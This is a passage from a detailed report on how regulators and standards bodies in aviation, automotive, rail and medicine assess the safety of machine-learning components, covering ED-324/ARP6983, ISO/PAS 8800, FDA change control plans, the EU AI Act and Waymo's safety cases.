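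Whether the companies still use what they received would be a better measure of the programmes' results than papers and downloads, which are easy to count but measure research activity. Someone could ask DEEL's 15 industrial partners which of the 100 deliveries are part of their engineering process two years later, and this would cost almost nothing compared with the programme. The answers would not show what the companies would have done without the programme. Airbus, for example, was already working on automatic landing.

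None of the three programmes reports that an assessor has accepted one of its results as evidence for a real product, which is the hardest test, although EASA's joint studies with companies come closer. Influence on standards is a reasonable substitute, but it is difficult to trace because clauses don't carry authors' names. SAFEXPLAIN also relies on this measure, reporting on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, that it gave standards committees practical processes and examples. The project at least set success criteria for each milestone and targets for the use of its results, but it wrote the criteria itself, so they are useful mainly for holding it to what it promised.

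### What happens when the money runs out

Critics of publicly funded research often say that a demonstrator ends with its grant. The staff move to other projects, the software stops working with newer versions of other programs, and, as the SMIRK team found, nobody wants to pay to store the data. The French auditors warn more broadly that a succession of short grants can fragment research and that such grants mostly pay for temporary jobs.

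DEEL responded by securing a second grant for a four-year phase that began in January 2024. Four of the seven people who wrote the first LARD paper also worked on the second, and without that continuity the unrealistic landings might never have been corrected. But the new grant only postpones the problem until the funding ends, at the end of 2027.

KI Absicherung passed its method on to standards committees. A standard outlasts a project and doesn't need a server, but it can't preserve the detailed experience of the engineers who tried the method.

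In a more ambitious effort, Confiance.ai's partners announced plans for a foundation in early 2024 and created a non-profit organisation in Brussels in September 2025. The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) describes the organisation's task as maintaining the programme's guidelines and about 50 tools, training engineers and advising members. More than 30 organisations, including research laboratories in eight countries, have joined and share the cost. The association published about 30 software releases during a one-year trial period.

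The French government also supported that trial year, so the association has not yet shown that it can operate on its members' money alone. Five of the nine companies that founded Confiance.ai helped lead the trial. The other four, Airbus, Atos, Renault and Valeo, did not, so the leaders included no aircraft or car manufacturer, although they did include Safran, which makes aircraft engines.

The association has persuaded one large carmaker to release a dataset for a public competition on checking welds. The company also chose how to combine several measures into a "trust score". Over a few months and more than a thousand submissions, the best score rose from 30 to 85. It is not obvious how the score relates to the number of faulty welds that reach a customer, and with so many attempts some entries will do well partly by luck. Pictures of welds are also evidently easier to release than the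 road data that driverless-car companies keep to themselves.

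## What will the aviation standard for machine learning allow, and why is it taking so long?

Aviation regulators leave much of the detail of safety assurance to industry committees. They can recognise a committee's document as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C for software. The planned document for machine learning has two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983, because two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it together. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) presents it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. It was still a draft in early December 2026.

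### How six months became seven years

EUROCAE announced the committee in June 2019 and gave it six months to write its first report, on where existing standards fall short (*New working group*, 2019). The report took 22 months. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that in this "statement of concerns" the committee concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new means of compliance. Most of the concerns, such as gaps in the training data and unintended behaviour that tests may not find, also apply to the pedestrian detector.

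The committee's second report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2024), followed in December 2024. It is a 25-page taxonomy and offers no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. That seems little for five years' work, though the members were also drafting the standard. They did need to agree on terms. Machine learning researchers, for example, use "validation data" to tune a model during development, whereas safety engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements are the right ones. EUROCAE (2024) quotes an SAE director calling a common language "an essential step".

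The standard has also missed its target dates. The table draws on the committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025) and current and earlier versions of the committee's web page (EUROCAE, *Artificial Intelligence*).

| Document | Earlier targets | Published, or current target |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of concerns (ER-022/AIR6988) | End of 2019 | April 2021 |
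| First edition of the standard (ED-324/ARP6983) | December 2025, then June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Use cases showing how to apply it | Second quarter of 2026 | June 2027 |

The standard is taking so long partly because the draft drew so many comments. SAE's first ballot on it closed in April 2025 with about 1,800, and the committee was still working through them in August. Discussing each for ten minutes would take nearly 38 eight-hour days. EUROCAE's 48 active groups held 257 meetings in 2025, about five each. Subgroups can settle many comments between meetings, but companies and regulators on two continents must agree on how to resolve the contested ones.

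EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the seventh draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026, but no result seems to be public. The committee is due to meet on 7 December 2026, just over three weeks before the current target date, so another delay would not be surprising.

### What a developer would have to do

The draft's central idea is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more trained models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers treat it as a single unit for assurance. For example, a network that looks for runways may rely on other software to shrink the camera image beforehand and to convert the network's output into a runway position afterwards. If the shrinking step distorts the image, it could make the network miss a runway even though nothing is wrong with the network itself.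 Grouping the pieces makes someone responsible for the combination, which is one of the things practitioners asked for.

A constituent may contain several separate pieces of software and hardware, or only part of one piece. Everything outside it stays under existing standards, so the committee did not have to reopen DO-178C.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, describes the development process as a W made of two V models. The first V starts with the requirements that the wider system passes down to the constituent, such as how far away it must detect a runway and in what weather. Developers check that these requirements are correct and complete. They then set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare the images, and divide them into sets for training,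 tuning and final testing. After training the model, they check the data, the processing steps and the model against the requirements.

At that point the model exists only on the development computers. In the second V, engineers turn it into software and hardware for the aircraft, using DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware, DO-254. They also have to show that the installed version performs like the trained one, because coarser arithmetic on the aircraft's computer could, for example, turn a borderline detection into a miss. Checking each piece separately cannot show this, so they have to assess the model within the surrounding software or system.

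The draft adjusts its objectives to the seriousness of a failure, so developers need less evidence for a function at level D than for one at level C. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same image, so the committee's presentation treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. EUROCAE's web page, however, still refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems.

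Since nearly every network gets some inputs wrong, "correct" can only mean that the network meets its performance requirements. Pai's airport-sign detector could be correct in this sense while failing on one image in ten. This definition is more workable than expecting developers to remove every known error, as ISO 26262 in effect does, but it makes the performance threshold extremely important. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", and relies on system-level requirements to guide that performance. An assessor would still need a derivation like Pai's to judge whether a threshold was strict enough.

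### What the first edition leaves out

The first edition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The model must stop learning before it enters service, and its integrity level must be no higher than C, or the equivalent for air traffic control systems. Level C generally means that a failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Levels B and A are for failures that could kill people.

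Pai's sign detector would qualify because a missed sign is a minor failure. A camera network that an airliner relied on to land itself would not qualify, and the ACAS Xu networks probably wouldn't either, since regulators usually expect level B for collision avoidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system. The Swedish SMILE team had hoped that a strict safety cage would let the network beside it meet only ordinary quality requirements. In an aircraft, the developer would presumably have to prove that such a cage worked independently of the network.

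The ban on learning in service is easier to justify. If an airline had 100 aircraft whose networks kept learning from their own flights, it would soon have 100 different networks, and the original test results would no longer apply to any of them.

According to the committee's presentation, these limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. They also reflect what the members could agree on. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA had already decided not to accept learned components at those levels for now. In May 2024, EUROCAE (2024) advertised a video about the committee's "MVP concept". The abbreviation presumably stands for "minimum viable product", a first version with only the essential features.

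The level C limit also makes sense for testing. Aviation guidance typically allows a failure of that severity about once in 100,000 flight hours, a target that testing can realistically support. But the target for level B is 100 times stricter, and the target for level A is 10,000 times stricter. There is no sign that the committee chose the limit for this reason.

The first edition also leaves out human factors and information security, although separate reports on both are due by the end of 2026. The omission of human factors is the most worrying. Most functions that fit within level C will probably advise a pilot or controller, so their safety depends on how that person uses the advice. If pilots stop checking a system's recommendations, a failure that the developers graded as minor may have more serious effects. EASA (2026) warns, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that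 people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Where the ideas came from

Some of the research from earlier joint programmes reached the committee. Bezzecchi and colleagues name three documents the committee considered when developing its basic concepts: a 2021 white paper from DEEL, the AMLAS guidance from York, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. This list is better evidence of influence than the programmes' own publication counts, although it does not show which clauses came from which document.

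The W-shaped process comes from EASA's work with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based landing systems. They published two reports titled *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), in 2020 and 2021. The first set out the process, using visual landing guidance as its example. Avionics News (2023) quotes an EASA announcement that credited the company with "crucial early capabilities on a path to certification". The FAA also worked with Daedalean, and Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reports that their research included flight tests of a neural-network landing system. Because Daedalean did not disclose its networks or training data, other researchers can adopt the process but cannot repeat the experiments.

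EASA developed these ideas further in concept papers published in 2021 and March 2024, which show applicants what evidence it expects. Their main concept is "learning assurance", the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model performs well enough on new inputs. One objective is for applicants to provide a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to measure its performance.

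How useful such a bound is depends on which data it uses. Suppose a tester measures the error rate on n independent images that played no part in development. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 100,000 images and δ = 0.001, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points. (A two-sided version of this formula gives the 26,393 images in Pai's example.)

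A bound based on the training images is much harder to obtain, because training may have picked a network that merely happens to fit those images. In the simplest version of the bound, ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), where N is the number of networks that training could have produced. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. If each uses eight bits, N is 2 to the power of 60 million, and the margin for 100,000 images is more than 1,400 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but an applicant would do better to keep a separate test set. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

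EASA's MLEAP project looked for practical ways to address this problem and two related ones: judging whether a dataset is complete and representative, and judging whether a model is robust. EASA calls these topics central to making AI assurance practicable.

### What the two regulators want

EASA is writing general rules first. In November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. EASA classifies systems by how much they leave to people: Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the integrity level. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes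 unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from unlabelled data.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. EASA also still had to publish a second proposal that adapts the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules or logic) and Level 3 systems.

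EASA's guidance therefore covers several techniques that the first edition of the standard does not. Bezzecchi and colleagues say EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time to support the agency's rules. The delay may have done little harm in that respect so far, because the rules are not finished either. EASA also wants the standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems, and to reflect experience from a wide range of research and certification projects.

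The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its 2024 roadmap, which recommends starting with less critical functions, using existing safety processes wherever they work, and approving models that no longer learn before considering those that do. The FAA has a more basic objection to the draft, which is that it concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on evaluating the finished one. (EUROCAE's web page no longer calls the document a "process standard", though that may be only a change of title.)

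The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of a model and show that the deployed system meets them. These are its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For a network that recommends cruising altitudes, an applicant might have to show how closely its answers match a conventional calculation, what it does with a temperature outside its intended range, and how much a slight change in the aircraft's weight alters the recommendation.

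The FAA is right that a team can follow every step and still produce a poor network. But good test results mean little if the test data came from the wrong conditions, and an assessor can only find that out from records of how developers chose and collected the data.

### The closest thing to an approved network

The altitude example is based on a real Collins Aerospace product, Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a function at level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

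The company gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions in which it would operate, details of the training data and process, and test results. They then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper", a document for settling questions that existing guidance does not answer. It applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Being only one part of the software did not entitle the network to any relief from the usual assurance requirements.

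This goes beyond research, but Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Darren Cofer of Collins, do not say whether any aircraft uses the function. An agreement on how to show compliance also comes before approval of a finished product. The case was easy, too, because engineers can check the network against the calculation it replaces, as they can with ACAS Xu.

In Europe, EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that certification projects were already using its concept papers through "special conditions", which are requirements for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. There is no public sign that EASA has granted one.

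### Who writes the standard

The committee describes its contributors as "industries, authorities, university". No public list seems to show how many members are academics. Most of the people who run it come from companies. Its chairs are Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales. The secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, works for Simmonds Precision Products, and EUROCAE previously listed him under Collins Aerospace. The document editor, David Redman, is from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research cooperative.

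Academics who were not members could register to comment on the draft in 2025, but they had only 45 days, starting on 1 August, when many European universities are on holiday. EASA also reaches researchers through a separate scientific committee of 11 experts, which it set up in 2022. EASA (2024) lists "Connecting Academia with EASA" as one of the committee's three areas of work. The committee advises EASA but does not draft the standard.

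Companies will therefore have a large say in a standard they will later have to meet. That was also true of the German carmakers' consensus on safety arguments. In aviation, however, regulators help write the standard and can refuse to recognise it, so a lenient standard would be of little use to the companies.

### Is the wait worth it?

The US Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) warns that regulators who move too quickly are more likely to produce conflicting rules that nobody can reconcile later. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that having to certify a system twice could make machine learning too expensive for aircraft. These arguments for agreement are sensible, but they are mainly about cost and come from manufacturers and their trade association.

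The safety reason for taking time over a standard is that a mistake in it can affect every product certified under it. Some of the 1,800 comments probably caught such mistakes. But the draft protects passengers mainly through its narrow scope, which would have worked just as well if the committee had published earlier and widened the scope later. Extra years improve a standard only if the committee uses them to gather experience, and few learned functions have gone far enough through certification to provide any.

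Seven years is not unusual in this field. EUROCAE's electronic hardware standard dates from 2000, and the group that began revising it in 2024 expects to publish in 2028. Publicly funded research can also be slow to appear. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American report on how to verify such systems, came out in June 2026, although the work it covers ended in September 2024.

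The fear that the standard will be outdated on publication is only partly justified. Ryan reports that EASA's September conference included research on large language models and reinforcement learning, and the first edition will not help with reinforcement learning. But sign detectors and altitude advisers still need networks that learn from labelled data and then stay fixed. Requirements for data quality, or for checking the installed model, should also still apply when network designs change. Some of the systems shown at the conference were modest. One finalist in an EASA competition helps crews compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot, another analyses safety reports, and a third helps engineers with certification.

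Until the standard is published, a company with such a product has to negotiate its own special condition or issue paper, possibly with both regulators. Some of the difficulty will remain after publication. Practitioners ask for practical guidance more often than anything else, and the committee's use cases are due six months after the standard. Until the use cases appear, each developer will have to work out how to apply the objectives to a particular network, and each assessor will have to decide whether the developer did so correctly.

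## What do the rules for cars, railways and medical devices now ask for?

Carmakers have had an international document on AI safety since December 2024, while the aviation committee is still finishing its own. Railway engineers have a draft that offers guidance but adds no requirements. In the United States, the medical device regulator has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. These industries differ largely in who decides whether the safety evidence is good enough.

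### Danger without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. But a car can hit a pedestrian even when every part works as its developers built it, for example because the neural network that processes its camera images misses the person in low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. Carmakers call the subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

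Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies, such as poor recognition of dark clothing, and for the conditions that make them dangerous, such as dusk. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can test a known hazardous scenario, change the design and test again. Unknown hazards are harder to deal with, because developers have to search for them on the road and in simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

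### From a rule about data to a set of images

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO limits it mainly to the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning, and it does not go into the details of deep neural networks, which most camera systems use.

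ISO says it keeps its requirements general because AI has so many uses in cars, and changes so quickly, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project must instead write its own safety case.

The document requires developers to write dataset requirements that address any weakness that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement. Developers must also be able to trace the dataset requirements to the safety requirements. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies this rule to a network that detects stop signs.

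| Step | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Limit for the vehicle | A permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Safety requirement | Correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres |
| Requirement on the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all the listed conditions |
| Requirement on the data | Images of every combination of those conditions that can occur |
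| Evidence | An analysis of how the images are distributed, which finds too little heavy rain |
| Remedy | Artificial images, with random samples checked for realism |

The listed conditions are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 1,728 combinations. The dataset has 43 types of sign, so even one image of each type in each combination would take about 74,000 images. The dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations cannot occur, but an assessor would want to know how many the developers excluded and why.

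The developers use generative AI to add rain and glare to images, and people check a sample of the results. They can tell whether the rain looks real, but not whether the network responds to it as it would to real rain. The photographs also come from German roads, although the car is meant for Britain. Hawkins has the developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add the British signs that are missing from German roads.

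People who did not work on the network assemble a separate set of images for the final test, with extra examples of difficult conditions. The network is supposed to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The evidence is a graph from DeepCert, a research tool that combines tests with formal verification. The graph shows that the chosen network keeps its precision above 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins does not say how thick a real fog this setting represents or how well a human driver would see in it, so the graph cannot support the comparison with a human driver.

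The example also shows that a limit can seem sensible and still allow many errors. Hawkins appears to require that the network report no stop sign in at least 99% of the frames that contain none. At 30 frames a second, the remaining 1% allows about 18 false detections a minute. The software that tracks objects from frame to frame would have to remove nearly all of them.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to give every test of an AI component a pass or fail criterion, though they choose the value themselves. If the network meets its requirements in only some conditions, they must tell the engineers responsible for the wider system, who might then, for example, forbid automated driving in thick fog. A team following the second rule would have had to report SMIRK's difficulty with the road worker instead of leaving it hidden in an average.

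Other testing advice is harder to apply to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends methods from ISO 26262, such as dividing inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour and testing a few from each, but this is hard to do with images.

### Research in the car standard

ISO does not credit individual clauses to anyone, but several ideas from research are recognisable in the document. It traces errors from root causes through insufficiencies to effects on safety, much as Burton's causal model did in 2022. An annex examines where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, as Salay and Czarnecki did in 2018. Another annex works through STPA, a hazard analysis method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

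At least one academic also had a formal way to contribute. Hawkins, a senior lecturer at York who co-wrote AMLAS, belongs to the British committee that follows the ISO subcommittee responsible for the document. His stop-sign example uses the same figures, 95% and 0.90, as the worked example by Paterson and colleagues, also from York. Hawkins's example shows how someone close to the standard expects people to use it, but a carmaker's engineers, working with their own data and a launch date, might describe using it differently.

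### A common base for other industries

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is meant for all industries. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which might include a small decision tree that an engineer can read. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can fill the gaps with other known methods. For Class III, nobody has yet identified methods that would fill the gaps. The classes help start a conversation with an assessor, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is whether a technology belongs in Class II or Class III. A carmaker could argue that its pedestrian detector belongs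 in Class II because many test methods exist, and an assessor could reply that nobody has shown those methods to be sufficient.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements" and was registered as a project in May 2024. Part 3 will give examples of application, which practitioners have been asking for. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026, and a committee draft still has further stages to go through. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts TR 5469's general approach to cars without using its classes.

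### Railways list the problems

EN 50716 is the European standard for railway software. In April 2026, the standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to it on machine learning, *Railway Applications* (2026). CENELEC's members had until 26 June to respond, and publication is forecast for April 2027.

The amendment adds no technical requirements. It describes problems that it says nobody can yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those in development. Most are familiar from the pedestrian detector: training data may be incomplete, and engineers cannot tell how much of a network their tests have covered or easily check that it has learned the right function. Networks are also vulnerable to attack and do not learn causes.

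Researchers such as Salay and Vidot had described most of these problems years earlier. The railway committee has therefore mainly used the research to identify problems. In its draft, the committee says that the usual methods for high-integrity software will need additions to deal with training and the trained network, but doesn't specify what would be enough. It does specify that the conventional software that trains and runs a network must meet the ordinary requirements for its integrity level.

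Much of the practical advice concerns AI tools that help engineers write code, tests or documents. A cloud-based tool may change without notice, so CENELEC advises recording the versions of its models and data, and considering a local copy. This advice is sensible, but it does not help a company that wants to use a camera to detect people on the track.

The committee says it added no requirements because railways and similar industries have no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning that it could cite. This reasoning is partly circular, since every committee could wait for another to go first. TS 22440 may eventually give committees something to cite. Until then, the caution is defensible, because a requirement that nobody knows how to check would create paperwork for assessors and do little to protect passengers.

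### Approving an update before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure called the predetermined change control plan for medical devices that manufacturers expect to retrain. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

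Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, and expects to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fresh test set, and to do no more than two percentage points worse than the old version on any type of scanner. A retrained network finds 370 of 400 strokes, or 92.5%. On one type of scanner, however, it finds only 30 of 40, where the old version found 34. It passes the first test and fails the second, so the company cannot release it under the plan. (A careful reviewer would also have asked for more than 40 strokes per scanner, because a result of 75% from so few has a margin of error of about 13 points.)

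The main advantage of such a plan is that the company commits itself before it sees the results. The SMIRK and Reluplex teams both accepted results that did not meet a requirement they had written. A manufacturer with an agreed plan would have to justify accepting such results to the regulator.

The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It includes example scenarios and a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan covers only changes that someone has foreseen, so it would not have helped with the hazard found in the prostate cancer software. The FDA also has draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which is on its "B-list" of documents to finalise.

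### Why medicine has 1,614 devices

The FDA updated its list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier, and reports that none uses generative AI. The true total may be higher, because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. IntuitionLabs quotes the agency's warning that the list is not comprehensive. The nearest equivalent in aviation is one agreement between Collins Aerospace and the FAA on how to show that a small network complies.

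Medicine has not necessarily solved the assurance problem. Most of the devices are for radiology, where a doctor can usually look at the same image and has more than a second to do so. The legal test is also different. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found in 2025 that 96% of the devices then listed had come through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

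Comparing a new device with an earlier one gives the manufacturer and the reviewer a definite reference, which helps when nobody knows how to set an absolute limit. But if the evidence for an early device was weak, later devices may inherit the weakness, because each has to match only the one before. The first learned landing system for an airliner will have no such predecessor.

### What Europe's AI Act requires, and when

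The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, among other things, to manage risks, use representative data, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve a suitable level of accuracy. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a product is high-risk if EU law on that kind of product requires an independent assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act in July 2026. An AI component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A pedestrian detector qualifies on both grounds. Software that only makes a machine more efficient is not a safety component unless its failure could hurt somebody.

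The dates depend on the product:

| AI safety component in | How the duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, through the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as factory robots | Through new rules under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains and aircraft | Through each industry's own law | "In due course" |
| Management of road traffic or electricity supply | Directly, through the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |

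A carmaker therefore does not have to show directly that it meets the Act's technical requirements, but the car industry's rules will eventually have to take them into account. EASA's proposal for aviation is an early example of industry rules doing this.

Makers of products under the Act itself will usually show compliance by following a harmonised standard, a European standard. A product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Few of these standards are ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. It covers how a company manages quality, so it does not set how often a network in an infusion pump may be wrong.

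Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes largely cosmetic and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo's underlying objection is that the Act demands too much. A company that would welcome strict rules also has reason to be frustrated, because the delay leaves it no clearer about what evidence to prepare.

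The transition could also discourage manufacturers from improving their AI systems. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a model before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the AI system's design. Redesigning a mediocre network to correct a weakness may therefore create more work than leaving it alone. The FDA's plans make improvement easier, so a manufacturer that sells in both markets may have opposite incentives for the same device.

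People who have to apply the Act already report trouble with it. The practitioners Wang and Groth interviewed wanted to know which steps, documents and checks would count as sufficient evidence. Only one of them worked in health care, but engineers and certification experts in other studies have asked for much the same thing, so the request probably does not depend on the industry.

### Should a standard contain the pass mark?

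Critics complain that such documents set goals without defining what result is good enough. Two suppliers can both follow ISO/PAS 8800 and choose very different limits, and the one with the stricter limit will probably have the more expensive product. An assessor who thinks a limit is too lenient cannot cite a clause that it violates.

Developers who need a number will also borrow one. The SMIRK team took its 93% from York's researchers, who had used it only as an illustration. Developers could easily borrow the 95% in the stop-sign example in the same way, especially since it now appears in a document from the British standards body.

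Defenders of the current approach reply that the right number depends on the use. Suppose two vehicles may each miss one stop sign in 100,000 miles. The first drives mostly on motorways and passes 50 stop signs every 1,000 miles, so it may miss one sign in 5,000. The second is a delivery van that works in a town and passes 500 every 1,000 miles, so it may miss only one in 50,000. A single pass mark for stop-sign detectors would be either too lenient for the van or stricter than the first vehicle needs. It also would not specify how many frames each system needs in order to recognise a sign.

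That is a good argument against setting a fixed accuracy for networks, but a much weaker one against setting any numbers at all. The calculation starts from one missed sign in 100,000 miles, which is a judgement about how much risk the public should accept and does not depend on the technology. Aviation guidance sets a tolerable failure rate in advance for each level of severity, so Pai could calculate a requirement for an airport sign detector. Hawkins's example starts from a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles but never gives the number, so a reader cannot check whether 95% of frames is strict enough.

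A standard could also specify how much statistical confidence a test must provide. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on designing thresholds, which may help developers who already know what risk the vehicle may pose. It does not determine that risk, because ISO leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the standards for the whole vehicle.

The FDA's plans show that case-by-case criteria can work when someone other than the developer agrees to them before the test. This takes a regulator's time for every product and requires reviewers who understand machine learning well enough to refuse a bad plan. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so no regulator agrees to their criteria beforehand.

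## How do companies already operating driverless cars argue that they are safe?

By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel. It did not need a federal regulator to approve its safety evidence first, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. States can add conditions, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless services and can restrict them, as it did with Waymo's in November 2026. But Waymo decides whether each new version of its software is safe enough to release, and it says the industry has no consensus on how to make that case (Waymo, 2025).

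### A safety case that stays inside the company

Waymo draws on UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, which gives a minimum list of topics to consider in a safety case but lets the company choose how to argue each one. Unlike ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 covers the complete product.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo argues that its driverless service is safe. The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo supports it with a claim for each of its evaluation methods, such as simulating emergencies that other drivers cause. For each method, the company has to argue that the pass criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. Waymo records these arguments in a table with one column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where it explains why it rejected the alternatives.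 These columns serve much the same purpose as the defeaters in other safety cases.

The paper explains the method but does not include the safety case, and nobody outside the company has to accept that case. The people who write it are independent of those who run the evaluations, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is better than letting engineers assess their own work, but all of these people work for the same company. In 2021, Waymo proposed that federal regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. This would give every manufacturer a reason to write a safety case, but each would still be judging its own.

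### Twelve criteria without published targets

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a release. Some concern processes, such as whether engineers have finished the planned hazard analyses. Others concern how the car drives, including how often it breaks traffic rules or stops where it shouldn't.

One criterion covers conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. Engineers compare how often and how severely the software crashes in these conflicts with how a model of a sober, attentive driver performs. Another criterion is a predicted collision rate, which engineers calculate from real collisions and simulations of how near misses could have ended. They then compare it with a rate for human drivers.

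Senior managers consider all twelve results together, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, as a device maker does under one of the FDA's change plans, but the paper does not include them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the full set is strict enough. According to the paper, industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and must first agree on what to measure.

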